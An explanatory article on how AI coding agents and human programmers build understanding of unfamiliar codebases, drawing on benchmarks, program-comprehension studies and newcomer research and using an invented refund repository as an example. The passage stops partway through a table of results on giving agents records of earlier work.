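# How AI coding agents build understanding of unfamiliar codebases, and where it fails

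## What does a coding agent start with in an unfamiliar codebase?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase in a loop. It chooses a tool call, such as opening a file or running a test, reads the result and chooses again. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language and the agent edits the code. Often the agent has never worked on that codebase, or has no memory of earlier sessions on it. It then has to find the relevant code, work out how that code behaves, and judge when it has read enough to start editing.

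Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the capabilities of public models that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report from the evaluation organisation METR, November 2026).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR calculates it from more than a hundred software tasks, which the agent typically completes several times faster than the expert. The experts start with little or no context, so METR likens them to a new hire or a freelance contractor and warns against comparing the agent with someone who already knows the project. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most real work draws on earlier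 conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with existing code. A long time horizon is therefore weaker evidence of how well an agent will work in a large codebase when much of what it needs to know is not in the task itself. Agents are also improving quickly. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A study that tested the best models of February 2026 may therefore understate what agents could do by December.

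### A repository with a refund problem

A codebase usually sits in a repository, a folder that holds a project's code, tests, configuration and documents along with the history of changes to them. The repository below is an invented one for an online shop, and is much smaller than a real one.

```
README.md               gives legacy/ as the home of the discount code (wrong)
config/handlers.json    {"refund": "refunds.by_item"}
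checkout.py             charges customers; imports pricing/discount.py
refunds/service.py      reads handlers.json, loads the handler listed there
refunds/by_item.py      the refund handler that runs today
refunds/simple.py       an old refund handler; imports legacy/discount.py
pricing/discount.py     apply_discount (live)
legacy/discount.py      apply_discount (dead)
tests/test_refunds.py   checks that refunds come out in whole cents
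```

Someone has filed an issue, the usual name for a bug report or request: "refunds ignore the customer's discount".

A Python file normally uses a function from another file by importing it, with a line that names the file and the function. Code that uses a function is its caller. Here `checkout.py` imports `apply_discount` from `pricing/discount.py` and calls it whenever a customer pays, so that version is live. The file in `legacy/` has a function with the same name, which applies rates the shop has since dropped. That function is dead code because nothing that runs in the shop today calls it. It still has a caller in `refunds/simple.py`, but the shop doesn't run that code today.

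The imports alone don't show whether `simple.py` ever runs. When a refund request arrives, `refunds/service.py` reads a JSON settings file and loads the handler named there (the code that deals with one kind of request). The file currently names `by_item.py`, which causes the bug by refunding the full list price without calling either version of `apply_discount`.

There is one more constraint. A customer with a 15% discount who returns an item listed at 1,999 cents is owed 1,699.15 cents, and the bank that pays out the refunds accepts whole cents only. No document mentions this project rule. A newcomer can learn it only from `tests/test_refunds.py`. (A test is a short program that runs part of the code and checks the result.)

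A correct fix touches one file. Programmers write such a change as a patch, in which a minus sign marks a line to remove and a plus sign a line to add:

```diff
--- a/refunds/by_item.py
+++ b/refunds/by_item.py
+from pricing.discount import apply_discount
+
 def refund(item, customer):
-    return item.price
+    return round(apply_discount(item.price, customer))
```

In *REPOMIRAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built traps much like these into real repositories to test agents. They rerouted imports through chains of intermediate files, placed lookalike files near the real one, and moved values out of the code into JSON files that the program loads at run time, without changing what the program does.

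An agent in the refund repository could trust the README and "repair" `legacy/discount.py`, which would change nothing for any customer. Or it could find the right handler but import `apply_discount` from the wrong folder, so refunds would follow the old rates. A test would still pass if it happened to use a customer whose rate never changed. Both are misaligned edits, meaning changes that look plausible and may pass tests but conflict with the system's structure, its rules or what the user needed. In AI safety, "misaligned" usually describes a model whose goals differ from the ones its developers intended. Here it describes the edit and implies no hidden aims in the model, since a hurried human who believed the README could also make the first edit.

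### The agent loop, the harness and the context window

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open `handlers.json`. The software around it, the harness, supplies that ability, and Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, accordingly define an agent as a model plus a harness. One turn of the loop goes like this:

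1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, together with a description of the tools it may use.
2. The model writes a tool call, for instance a command to list every line in the repository that contains `apply_discount`.
3. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the longer conversation back to the model, and so on until the model stops calling tools or the run reaches a limit on steps or cost.

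An agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. Most of what researchers know about how agents read code comes from trajectories.

Mini-SWE-agent, a research harness, fits its whole loop into about 100 lines of Python, with the command line as its only tool. Claude Code has 43 tools, and the commercial harnesses add permission checks, memory that lasts between sessions and helper agents. Barbaste and colleagues note that Mini-SWE-agent's reported benchmark results are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, but the comparison is loose because the results come from different models and dates.

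The harness still affects how well a model performs. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a set of real bug reports from open-source projects with an early harness that fetched code for the model, and 28.3% with a better one. The model and both harnesses are long out of date, but any finding about how a model reads code still applies to that model in a particular harness.

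The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The task, the tool calls and the contents of every file the agent has opened share that space. Working on a task does not change the model, so its only other knowledge of the repository is whatever it retained from training. In a long session the harness may drop or summarise earlier parts of the conversation, and a detail omitted from the summary is lost until the agent opens the file again. The nine files of the refund repository would fit easily, but a codebase of several million lines would not. The agent then has to choose what to read, and it knows very little when it makes its first choices.

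### Before the first tool call

At that point the agent has the task text, the harness's own prompt, perhaps an instruction file, and whatever the model learned in training.

The task text may contain little detail. The refund issue is five words long and mentions no file or function. The words "refunds" and "discount" match names in the repository, so a search will quickly return results, but it will find the dead `discount.py` as easily as the live one.

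An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, describes how coding agents should work in a repository, and many harnesses find and load it automatically. The refund repository has no instruction file.

A coding agent starts with general knowledge from training. A model trained on a lot of Python will look for tests in a folder called `tests` and treat a folder called `legacy` with caution. If the repository is public, the training data may also have included the code itself. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which advanced models could give the path of the faulty file with up to 76% accuracy without seeing the repository's structure. The models probably inferred some paths from the wording of the issue and likely recalled others, because OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents recall in three then-current models, GPT-5.2,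 Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Given a fragment of an issue about the login code of Django, a widely used web framework, GPT-5.2 named the file and method and reproduced the exact condition that the human fix had added. In another Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning correctly placed the parameter at around version 4.1 of Django.

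An agent gets no such help with a private repository like the shop's. Its success on Django therefore depends on both what it finds in the code and what it remembers, and may overstate how well it would do on code it hasn't seen. Memory can also mislead the agent, because the version the model recalls may differ from the one in the folder.

### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

Django appears in these examples because it is one of the 12 open-source Python projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks used in much of the research on coding agents. Each task starts from an issue that the project's maintainers have already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, which the research group Epoch AI describes as what a maintainer would see. The agent does not get the human fix (the "gold patch") or the tests that will decide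 its score.

When the agent has finished, the benchmark's software applies its patch and runs two sets of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed before and should go on passing, which guards against damage elsewhere. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes. (Programmers call this testing software a harness as well. It wraps a whole agent in order to examine it, and "harness" on its own always means the software around the model here.)

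In the refund repository, a FAIL_TO_PASS test would simulate a customer with a 15% discount returning the 1,999-cent item and expect a refund of 1,699 cents. The existing whole-cents test would be PASS_TO_PASS. It passes today because list prices are whole numbers, but it could fail if an agent applied the discount and forgot to round.

The tests are an imperfect measure of whether a fix works. To build the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three people on each, and removed 68.3% of them for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the remaining tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, and found that 59.4% of them still had material faults. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions,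 so a working fix that used any other name would fail. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, citing these faults and the evidence of recall.

The tasks also tend to be small. The developers who screened them estimated that 196 of the 500 would take under 15 minutes to fix and only 45 would take more than an hour. Li and colleagues cite a finding that over 80% of the tasks need edits to a single file. Researchers who study how agents read code, including Li and colleagues, still use the benchmark, but its scores don't measure how much of the code an agent read. A pass means only that the patched program behaved as the tests required.

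### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers can measure an agent's reading by comparing the files it opened with the files the task needed. Suppose an agent opens 10 files, including 4 of the 5 it needed. Precision is the share of opened files that were needed, 4/10 = 0.4. Recall is the share of needed files that the agent opened, 4/5 = 0.8. The six files it read unnecessarily lower its precision, and the one it missed lowers its recall.

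F1 combines the two into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This agent's F1 is 0.64/1.2, or about 0.53. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. An agent that opened all 1,000 files of a repository to find the 5 it needed would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.005. Its F1 would be about 0.01, while a plain average of the two would be about 0.5. The same measures work for functions or lines instead of files.

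These measures depend on which files count as needed. A common and convenient choice is the set of files that the gold patch changes. That is reasonable for localisation, the job of finding the places to edit, but it is a poor measure of understanding. The correct refund patch changes only `by_item.py`. An agent that opened that file, `service.py`, `handlers.json`, the live `discount.py` and the test would have a precision of 0.2, although it learned something it had to know from each of the five. An agent that opened only `by_item.py` would score 1.0 on all three measures without knowing which `apply_discount` to import or that the bank rejects fractions of a cent.

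## How do people come to understand a program they did not write?

A programmer who takes on the refund issue has to find the files that matter and work out how they fit together. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied how people do this since the 1970s. They ask programmers to think aloud while reading unfamiliar code, test how much of it they remember, or record which parts they open. As programmers work, they build a mental model, an internal picture of what a program does, how its parts connect and why.

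*Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) compares six theories of how programmers form a mental picture of a program. In all six, programmers match what they already know (the language, common algorithms, how a shop works) against what they find in the code. The theories disagree mostly about where the programmer starts.

### Guesses, beacons and conventions

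In the theory that Ruven Brooks published in 1983, the programmer starts with a guess about the whole program and works down towards the code. Tiemens (1989), in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*, sets out the steps:

1. The programmer forms a primary hypothesis, such as "this program produces invoices", on the first scrap of information. The program's name is usually enough.
2. The primary hypothesis leads to narrower ones, and the programmer follows one line of them down before trying another.
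3. Once a hypothesis is specific enough to check, the programmer scans the code for a beacon, a visible detail that signals a particular operation. Two loops around a comparison and a swap are a beacon for sorting.
4. The programmer ties those lines of code to the hypothesis and goes back to the next one that still needs checking.

A programmer who reads the refund issue can immediately form a primary hypothesis that some code calculates refunds and fails to subtract the discount. Two narrower hypotheses follow: one file calculates the refund, and a function somewhere calculates discounts. The name `apply_discount` is a beacon for that function, but it appears in two files and fits the hypothesis equally well in both. `refunds/simple.py` is more misleading because it contains both a refund and a discount. A programmer who opened it first might decide that the shop does discount its refunds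 and that the customer must be complaining about the rate.

A wrong guess of this kind can last because, as Tiemens explains, people rarely come up with many alternative hypotheses and tend to keep interpreting the code to fit the one they have.

The evidence for beacons is better than for the rest of the theory, which Brooks based on self-observation. Susan Wiedenbeck had programmers study a short program and then write down what they remembered. According to Tiemens, experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines and 47% of the others, while novices recalled 13% and 30%. The novices' figures partly reflect the program's layout, since they mostly remembered the beginning and the beacons came later. The experiment suggests that experts notice beacons, but it did not test whether a hypothesis led them to look for beacons.

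Experts also know what code usually looks like. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich (1984) proposed that experts have a stock of programming plans, which are generic fragments for routine jobs such as keeping a running total, and know the conventions for combining them, called rules of discourse. When Soloway and Ehrlich removed a line from a program, programmers tended to fill in the line that the plan called for. Experts did significantly better on code that followed the usual plans than on code that did not.

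Many programmers would recognise the plan in `refunds/service.py`: read a setting, load the code it names and pass the request on. But the refund repository breaks the convention of "no dead code", which von Mayrhauser and Vans give as an example of a rule of discourse. Both `legacy/discount.py` and `refunds/simple.py` are dead code. A programmer who assumes that people delete unused code has good reason to believe that `simple.py` still runs.

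Stanley Letovsky looked at smaller events, the remarks that programmers make from one minute to the next. *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987) reports what professionals said as they thought aloud over a program, much of which consisted of questions and of conjectures about the answers. Von Mayrhauser and Vans describe three types of conjecture, which in the refund repository might look like this:

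- **What:** "`simple.py` is probably the handler for ordinary refunds."
- **How:** "The service must find its handler through that JSON file."
- **Why:** "They check for whole cents because fractions look untidy on a receipt."

Only the second of the three conjectures is correct, though all sound reasonable. In Letovsky's model, a programmer keeps track of what the program is for, how the code is built and which part serves which purpose. Some of the links between code and purpose stay unresolved. For example, a newcomer can learn from the whole-cents test that refunds must come out in whole cents, but the test contains nothing about the bank. A programmer may never discover that the conjecture about receipts was wrong, because rounding the refund is correct either way.

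### Control flow first, purpose later

In Nancy Pennington's account, programmers start with the code and build their understanding up from it. In *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1986), she asked whether experienced programmers remember code by its control flow (the order in which statements run) or by the plans it carries out. The two often group the same lines differently. In one test program, the line that sets `TOTAL-ORDERS` to zero sits among other set-up lines that run before the main loop, but it belongs to the same plan as a line inside the loop that adds each new order to the total.

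Pennington tested 80 professional programmers, 40 who worked in COBOL and 40 in FORTRAN. Each studied eight 15-line segments for four and a half minutes apiece, then saw lines one at a time and said whether each had been in the segment. The test used priming, an effect in which seeing one item speeds up recognition of another stored close to it in memory. On average, programmers recognised a line 105 milliseconds faster after a line from the same control-flow unit than after a line from the same plan. For the quarter who had understood the segments best, the difference was 237 milliseconds.

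These differences were small, and the programs were 15-line segments with no connections to other files. In a second study, 40 professionals read and modified programs of moderate length. They too understood the control flow first, but the results suggested that the task could change which relations dominated their understanding later.

Pennington calls the programmer's early picture the program model and the later one, in terms of the real world, the situation model. The refund bug shows why a programmer needs both. The faulty line in `refunds/by_item.py` is `return item.price`. The control flow is fine, since the function receives an item and a customer and returns the price. The programmer can see the fault only by thinking about a shop, where a customer who bought at a discount would get back more than they paid.

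Von Mayrhauser and Vans combined these accounts into an integrated model, in which a programmer switches between working down from a hypothesis, following the control flow and thinking about the real-world situation, depending on what they find in the code. Someone fixing the refund bug might start from the hypothesis that `service.py` calculates refunds, then find that it only loads a file chosen elsewhere. If they don't know that technique, they have to read the code statement by statement. The JSON file leads them to `by_item.py`, where they go back to thinking about customers and money, and now wonder which `apply_discount` reflects today's rates.

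The integrated model is plausible partly because almost anything a programmer did would fit it, so it is more useful for describing behavior than for predicting it. The evidence available in 1995 was also thin for programs of realistic size. In their survey, von Mayrhauser and Vans found only one experiment on a program of more than 40,000 lines and two on programs between 900 and 40,000 lines. They add that most of the models assume the reader wants to understand all of the code, although someone fixing a bug usually does not.

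### How programmers look for what they need

Later researchers watched programmers make changes in ordinary development tools. Ko, Myers and colleagues (2006), in *An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information during Software Maintenance Tasks*, gave developers an unfamiliar program and 70 minutes to work on two bugs and three new features. The developers moved back and forth between three activities:

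- **Searching.** They looked for relevant code by eye and with search tools. They often chose their search terms from limited or misleading cues, and many searches failed.
- **Relating.** When they found something relevant, they followed its connections to other code, then came back to it and followed others.
- **Collecting.** They kept what they expected to need again by leaving files open in tabs or a window scrolled to the right place. Later work disturbed those arrangements, and they had to find the code a second time.

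On average, the developers spent 35% of their time on the mechanics of moving within and between files. Searches can also give misleading cues. For example, a search for "discount" in the refund repository misses `by_item.py`, which has the bug because it never mentions a discount.

Sillito, Murphy and De Volder (2006), in *Questions Programmers Ask During Software Evolution Tasks*, concentrated on what programmers want to know. They ran one study with newcomers to a medium-sized program and another with industrial programmers who were changing code they already knew, and catalogued 44 kinds of question. The questions fall into four groups according to how much of the code they involve. For the refund issue they might run as follows:

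| What the programmer is trying to do | A question about the refund issue |
| --- | --- |
| Find a place to start | Where does the shop calculate a refund? |
| Build on that place | What calls the function `refund`? |
| Understand several connected pieces | How does a request get from `service.py` to `by_item.py`? |
| Relate one group of pieces to another | If refunds use the discount code from checkout, what else changes? |

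A text search can answer the question of what calls a function, at least when the call is written out. The answer to the last question depends on several files, and the programmer has to assemble it from many smaller answers.

Information foraging theory tries to explain why programmers go where they do. Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed it in the 1990s from biologists' models of how animals look for food, to describe how people look for information. The reader follows "scent", meaning cues that suggest what lies at the other end of a link. For programmers, as Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) summarise the research, the cues include file names, the names of functions and variables, and the calls between pieces of code. The theory also counts the cost of moving. A forager does best by maximising the rate of gain:

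R = G / (T_between + T_within)

A reader gains useful information at a rate of G / (T_between + T_within), where G is the amount of useful information, T_between is the time spent getting from one place to the next, and T_within is the time spent reading there. Suppose the first two minutes in any file yield four useful facts and the next two minutes yield only one more. If finding another file takes one minute, leaving after two minutes yields 4/3, or about 1.3 facts a minute, while staying for four yields 5/5, or 1, so leaving early is better. If finding another file takes ten minutes, leaving early yields 4/12, or about 0.33, while staying yields 5/14, or about 0.36, so staying is better. The harder it is to get around a program, the longer a reader should stay in the open file, and the fewer files they will see in a given time.

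The formula assumes that readers can judge roughly how useful a file will be before they open it. For anyone fixing the refund bug, `legacy/discount.py` has a strong scent and `config/handlers.json` has hardly any, but the file they need is `config/handlers.json`.

### Systematic and as-needed reading

In *Mental models and software maintenance* (1987), Littman, Pinto and colleagues videotaped experienced programmers adding a feature to a program that managed personnel records. Some read systematically, tracing how data moved through the whole program before they changed anything. Others read as needed, studying only the parts that seemed relevant to the new feature. Only the systematic readers produced working changes. Littman and colleagues concluded that these readers had gained causal knowledge of how the program's parts affected one another, and that the others missed interactions because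 they lacked it.

*Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (Letovsky and Soloway, 1986) shows how such a failure happens. Letovsky and Soloway taped six professionals trying to add a command to a personnel database program of about 300 lines. The command had to restore a record deleted earlier in the same session. Three of the six finished within the 90 minutes allowed.

One programmer, writing a command to restore a record, used the existing delete command as a template. That command had a line that adds one to a counter, which the documentation described as the number of changes made to the database. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so", the programmer said, and copied the line. But the program uses the counter when the session ends to decide whether to save the database. Restoring a record undoes a change, so the new command should have subtracted one. The line that would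 have made this clear was in the main routine, which the programmer was not looking at. The mistake was mild, since the program would only save more often than necessary.

Another line in the delete command set a record pointer to zero. Four of the six programmers visibly reacted to it. One of them traced the pointer through the code and found that the line stopped a later search from reusing the deleted record. Another decided at once that zero meant "no such record", which agreed with the documentation but was wrong. Letovsky and Soloway call a plan delocalized when its lines are scattered around the program. They found that readers rarely look for the other lines and settle for an explanation that fits the code in front of them.

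In *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, Koenemann and Robertson (1991) came to a different view of as-needed reading. Their 12 participants averaged 7.6 years of programming experience and regularly worked with large programs. Each had to make one of four changes to a text formatter, a well-structured Pascal program of 636 lines without comments. They asked the experimenter for one piece of code or documentation at a time and explained each request aloud.

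None of the participants read systematically. On average they looked at about a fifth of the program's functions and procedures, which made up less than a third of its lines. Nobody studied more than about half of the code, and one person managed with a tenth. About 24% of the functions and procedures never came to a participant's attention, even as a name in a chart or a call from elsewhere in the code. The participants started with overviews and charts, guessed from names where the relevant code would be, and began to write as soon as they reached it. One who had seen `putfoot` correctly guessed that there would be a `puthead`. They used the written descriptions of the code mainly when they were stuck, and one participant ignored the rest of the descriptions after a single misleading one.

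Koenemann and Robertson report that these programmers generally did well, though they also missed some interactions between distant parts of the code. They believe the participants would have noticed most of those mistakes if they had been able to run the program. They attribute the difference from Littman's results to program size, because reading all the code soon takes too much effort as a program grows.

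But the two studies answer different questions. Littman and colleagues compared the success of programmers who read in different ways. Koenemann and Robertson could not, because nobody in their sample read systematically. Their study is good evidence of what experts do when told to make a small change efficiently, but it doesn't show whether the same experts would have made fewer mistakes if they had read more. Littman's result is also limited, because the programmers chose how to read. Careful programmers may both read more and make fewer mistakes, so the reading itself may not explain their success. Studies that rely on recordings of people thinking aloud also tend to have few participants because the recordings take so long to analyse, as Letovsky and Soloway acknowledge of their own method.

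In *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas set out to test the effect of program size. They give the length of Littman's program as only 200 lines, and used a library system of 3,600 lines of Java instead. They expected systematic reading to do worse at that size. Thirty-eight computer science students each made two changes to the system in a session of about six hours. The researchers identified 22 systematic readers and 16 as-needed readers from logs of the students' actions and, for many of the students, records of what they said or wrote about their work.

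| | Systematic (22) | As-needed (16) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First change correct | 82% | 62% |
| Second change correct | 86% | 75% |
| Both correct | 73% | 50% |
| Median time, first change | 53 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Median time, second change | 59 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Median time, both changes | 112 minutes | 107 minutes |

The systematic readers were slower on the first change and faster on the second, which suggests that what they had learned about the program was still useful. A programmer who will make only one change gets less out of the same reading. The gap in correctness, 16 students out of 22 against 8 out of 16, could be due to chance alone. The students also chose their own strategy, although the systematic group did not contain a larger share of people with above-average knowledge.

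The studies are also hard to compare because they define "systematic" differently. Littman's systematic readers traced data through the whole program. Karahasanović and colleagues counted anyone who first tried to get an overview, whether by reading the documentation, reading the code or running the program. Some of Koenemann and Robertson's participants began with the general descriptions and might have met that definition. Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *GazePrinter* that the categories overlap, and that the same person may read a program as needed the first time and systematically later.

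The studies agree more on where as-needed reading goes wrong. People who read this way usually find the code they have to edit, but they can miss how it connects to code elsewhere. A reader can avoid the dead code in the refund repository by checking which refund handler the shop loads and which discount code the checkout uses, which takes far less reading than the whole program would.

### Naur's argument that the text is not enough

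All of these studies assume that a programmer with enough time can understand a program from its code and documents. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought this was a mistake. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that the main product of programming is the insight programmers gain, which he calls a theory, and that the program text is secondary.

1. **To have a theory is to be able to do certain things.** Naur takes this sense of the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person with a theory of something can act intelligently and can also explain what they are doing, answer questions about it and defend it.
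2. **Programmers who built a program know more than its documents contain.** They can explain how each part relates to the world outside, say why it is the way it is, and respond sensibly when somebody asks for a change.
3. **Nobody can write all of this knowledge down.** To make a change well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur holds that no set of rules can capture what makes two situations similar in the relevant way.
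4. **The theory therefore exists only in people.** New programmers acquire it by working closely with those who have it. When the last of those people leave, the program is dead in Naur's sense, even if it still runs, and nobody can fully recover its theory from the documents.

Naur supports the argument with two cases from industry. In one, a group of programmers wanted to extend another group's compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run). They had the full code, design notes and access to the original group. Even so, several of their proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have spoiled the design. The original group saw the problem at once and suggested simpler solutions.

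The second step is the easiest to accept. Suppose the refund shop starts offering store credit. Someone who knows that the whole-cent rule comes from the bank will see that the credit doesn't have to be in whole cents, even though the test suggests otherwise, because no bank is involved.

The same example is also a problem for the third step, because a one-line comment about the bank would have answered the question. Koenemann and Robertson recommend this kind of documentation, which records why the designers chose one solution over another. Naur could reply that the comment helps only with questions its author foresaw, and that the next request will raise a different one. That seems right, but it shows only that documentation will always have gaps, not that readers cannot fill them. People routinely learn from a few examples to recognise similarities that they couldn't state as rules, and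 a program and its history contain plenty of examples.

The fourth step is therefore too strong if it means that a stranger can never understand a program well enough to change it. Koenemann and Robertson's participants made their changes in 15 to 44 minutes, with no help from the people who wrote the formatter. But the program was short and tidy, and each participant changed it only once. Naur was concerned with large programs that people keep modifying for years, where each patch by someone who misunderstands the design makes the design harder for the next person to see. Two cases cannot establish how often that happens, and none of the experiments on reading could have detected it, since the longest ended after about six hours.

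## What holds back human newcomers, and do agents face the same barriers?

Naur thought that new programmers learn a program by working closely with people who already understand it. Someone who joins a project also has to install its tools, find something to work on and learn whom to ask.

*The Hard Life of Open Source Software Project Newcomers* (Steinmacher, Wiese and colleagues, 2014) analysed 33 written accounts of what makes joining an open-source project hard. Nine came from students who had just contributed to Firefox, LibreOffice or JabRef for a course. The other 24 came from people on developer mailing lists and forums, some new and some with more than three years on their project. The accounts described 38 barriers. The most common was finding a first task, which came up in nine accounts. Trouble setting up the software came up in six, but nobody with more than three years on a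 project mentioned it, perhaps because they had solved that problem long ago.

Four years earlier, Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues interviewed 18 people for *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*. Each had joined a different project at IBM, nearly all within the previous year. Most were experienced, so their difficulties had more to do with the project than with starting a first job. Begel and Simon studied first jobs in *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, watching eight recent graduates at Microsoft for a total of 85 hours. According to *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), notes on a talk by Begel, the graduates' problems came mainly from poor communication rather than a lack of technical skill.

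These small interview and observation studies are good evidence that a barrier exists but poor evidence of how common it is. The list of barriers is still growing. *An Exploratory Study on the Evidence of Hackathons' Role* (2023) had to extend a later classification by Steinmacher's group after reviewing seven newer papers.

Most of the barriers fall under six headings, and an agent's position differs from one to the next.

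| Barrier | How an agent compares with a human newcomer |
| --- | --- |
| Finding a starting point | Doesn't have to choose a task, but still has to find the code |
| Setting up the build | Works quickly, but still needs people to grant access |
| Understanding the structure | Usually knows the language, but not the design |
| Outdated documents | Much the same |
| Unwritten rules | Worse off |
| Getting answers from people | Worse off, because it seldom asks |

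### Starting points, set-up and structure

One of Steinmacher's students wrote, "We do not know what is easy when we join a project". An agent usually doesn't face this barrier because a person assigns its task. It still has to find the right code, which the students also found hard. *Stratum* (Sehgal, 2026) examined 752 real bug fixes and found that the median fix changed two files. Those files and the ones they import directly made up less than 10% of the repository. But 47% of the pairs of files that programmers had changed together were not connected, even indirectly, through imports or tests. An agent that only follows imports will miss such links, as it would miss `handlers.json` in the refund repository.

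Half of the IBM newcomers said that being able to compile and run the product helped them most. Getting to that point took between one week and two months. Some had to wait for a purchase or login details, and others had installation instructions that were incomplete or badly out of date. An agent can try installation commands much faster than a person, but it can't approve a purchase or issue its own login details.

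Benchmarks mostly don't test how well agents handle set-up, because researchers usually do most of it for them. For example, *SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the exact commands for copying and installing each project. Without a working set-up, an agent can't run tests to catch its own mistakes. In the refund repository, it could forget to round the refund and never see a test fail.

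Once they could run the product, the IBM newcomers mostly needed to know how particular components were designed and how they behaved at run time. This was often the least documented part of the project, so they asked questions, looked for examples and used trial and error. The newcomers in Steinmacher's study also had trouble with unfamiliar frameworks and programming languages. Agents largely avoid this problem because of their training, but they still have to work out how a private project fits together.

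Kuang and colleagues tested whether newcomers could follow an expert's route through the code. They recorded where experts looked while working on two medium-sized Java codebases, then showed this to novices in the code editor. In an experiment with 40 novices, those who had the display read the files in an order significantly closer to the experts'. They also seemed to need less time and mental effort, though the evidence for this was weaker. Novices can follow an expert's route without knowing why the expert took it, so a better reading order does not guarantee a better mental model of the code.

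Written tours of a codebase are an alternative. Kuang and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to have language models write them for new developers. The explanations lacked priorities, links and context, and repeated what was in the code's comments.

### Outdated documents and unwritten rules

Fifteen of Steinmacher's 33 accounts mentioned problems with documentation, which was missing, scattered, unclear or out of date. Other respondents praised their documentation. The IBM newcomers found detailed documents valuable even when not fully up to date.

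One of the newcomers could not complete an assigned test and told his mentor, who found that the test document was outdated and corrected it. An agent misled by the refund shop's README could find the mistake by reading the code, but it has no mentor to tell it to check.

Unwritten rules are harder because there may be nothing to check against. Another IBM newcomer was working on a bug report when a colleague told him that the team had built the feature that way intentionally, to comply with a standard. An agent with only the report and the code would probably have changed it.

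A project's history sometimes preserves such reasons. Newcomers at IBM used old bug reports and the linked code changes to work out why the code looked as it did, but this failed when the description was only "Bug Fixed". Agents can read the same history if the harness gives them access. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method that turns reviewers' accepted comments into lasting instructions for an agent, which could record a rule after someone first breaks it.

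*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR that is useful here as history. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer when they could use AI than when they couldn't. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

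Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that, according to the developers, the AI did not use important unwritten knowledge about the project. Another was familiarity with the code, since AI slowed developers down more on tasks they knew well. Both would fit with the idea that developers who already know a project's rules gain little from a tool that lacks this knowledge, and have to correct its work. But the evidence on unwritten knowledge is self-reported, and the trial was too small to test the reasons separately.

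The slowdown is out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated in February that AI cut the time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though either figure could be due to chance. METR thinks both figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

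In a later survey by METR (2026), the median self-reported gain in the value of people's work from AI was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR doubts that the gain is that large, and the first trial showed that such self-reports can be very wrong. Neither the second trial nor the survey shows whether agents have become better at picking up unwritten knowledge.

### What an agent loses between sessions

Human newcomers forget some of what they learn about a codebase, but they carry the rest from one task to the next. A programmer who fixes the refund bug on Monday will still know on Tuesday that `legacy/discount.py` is dead code. An agent often starts Tuesday's task without that knowledge, unless the harness has saved it or someone has put it in a document such as an instruction file.

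Several groups tested in 2026 whether giving agents a record of earlier work solves this. Zhu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work through a set of tasks in Claude Code, and saved both the full trajectories and the short summaries at the end of them. Then they gave it 99 related tasks under five conditions:

| What the agent had from earlier tasks | Related tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 26.3% |
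| The most relevant summary | 34.3% |
| All the summaries, to choose from | 22.2% |
| The most relevant full trajectory | 27.3% |
| All the full trajectories, to choose from | 26.3% |

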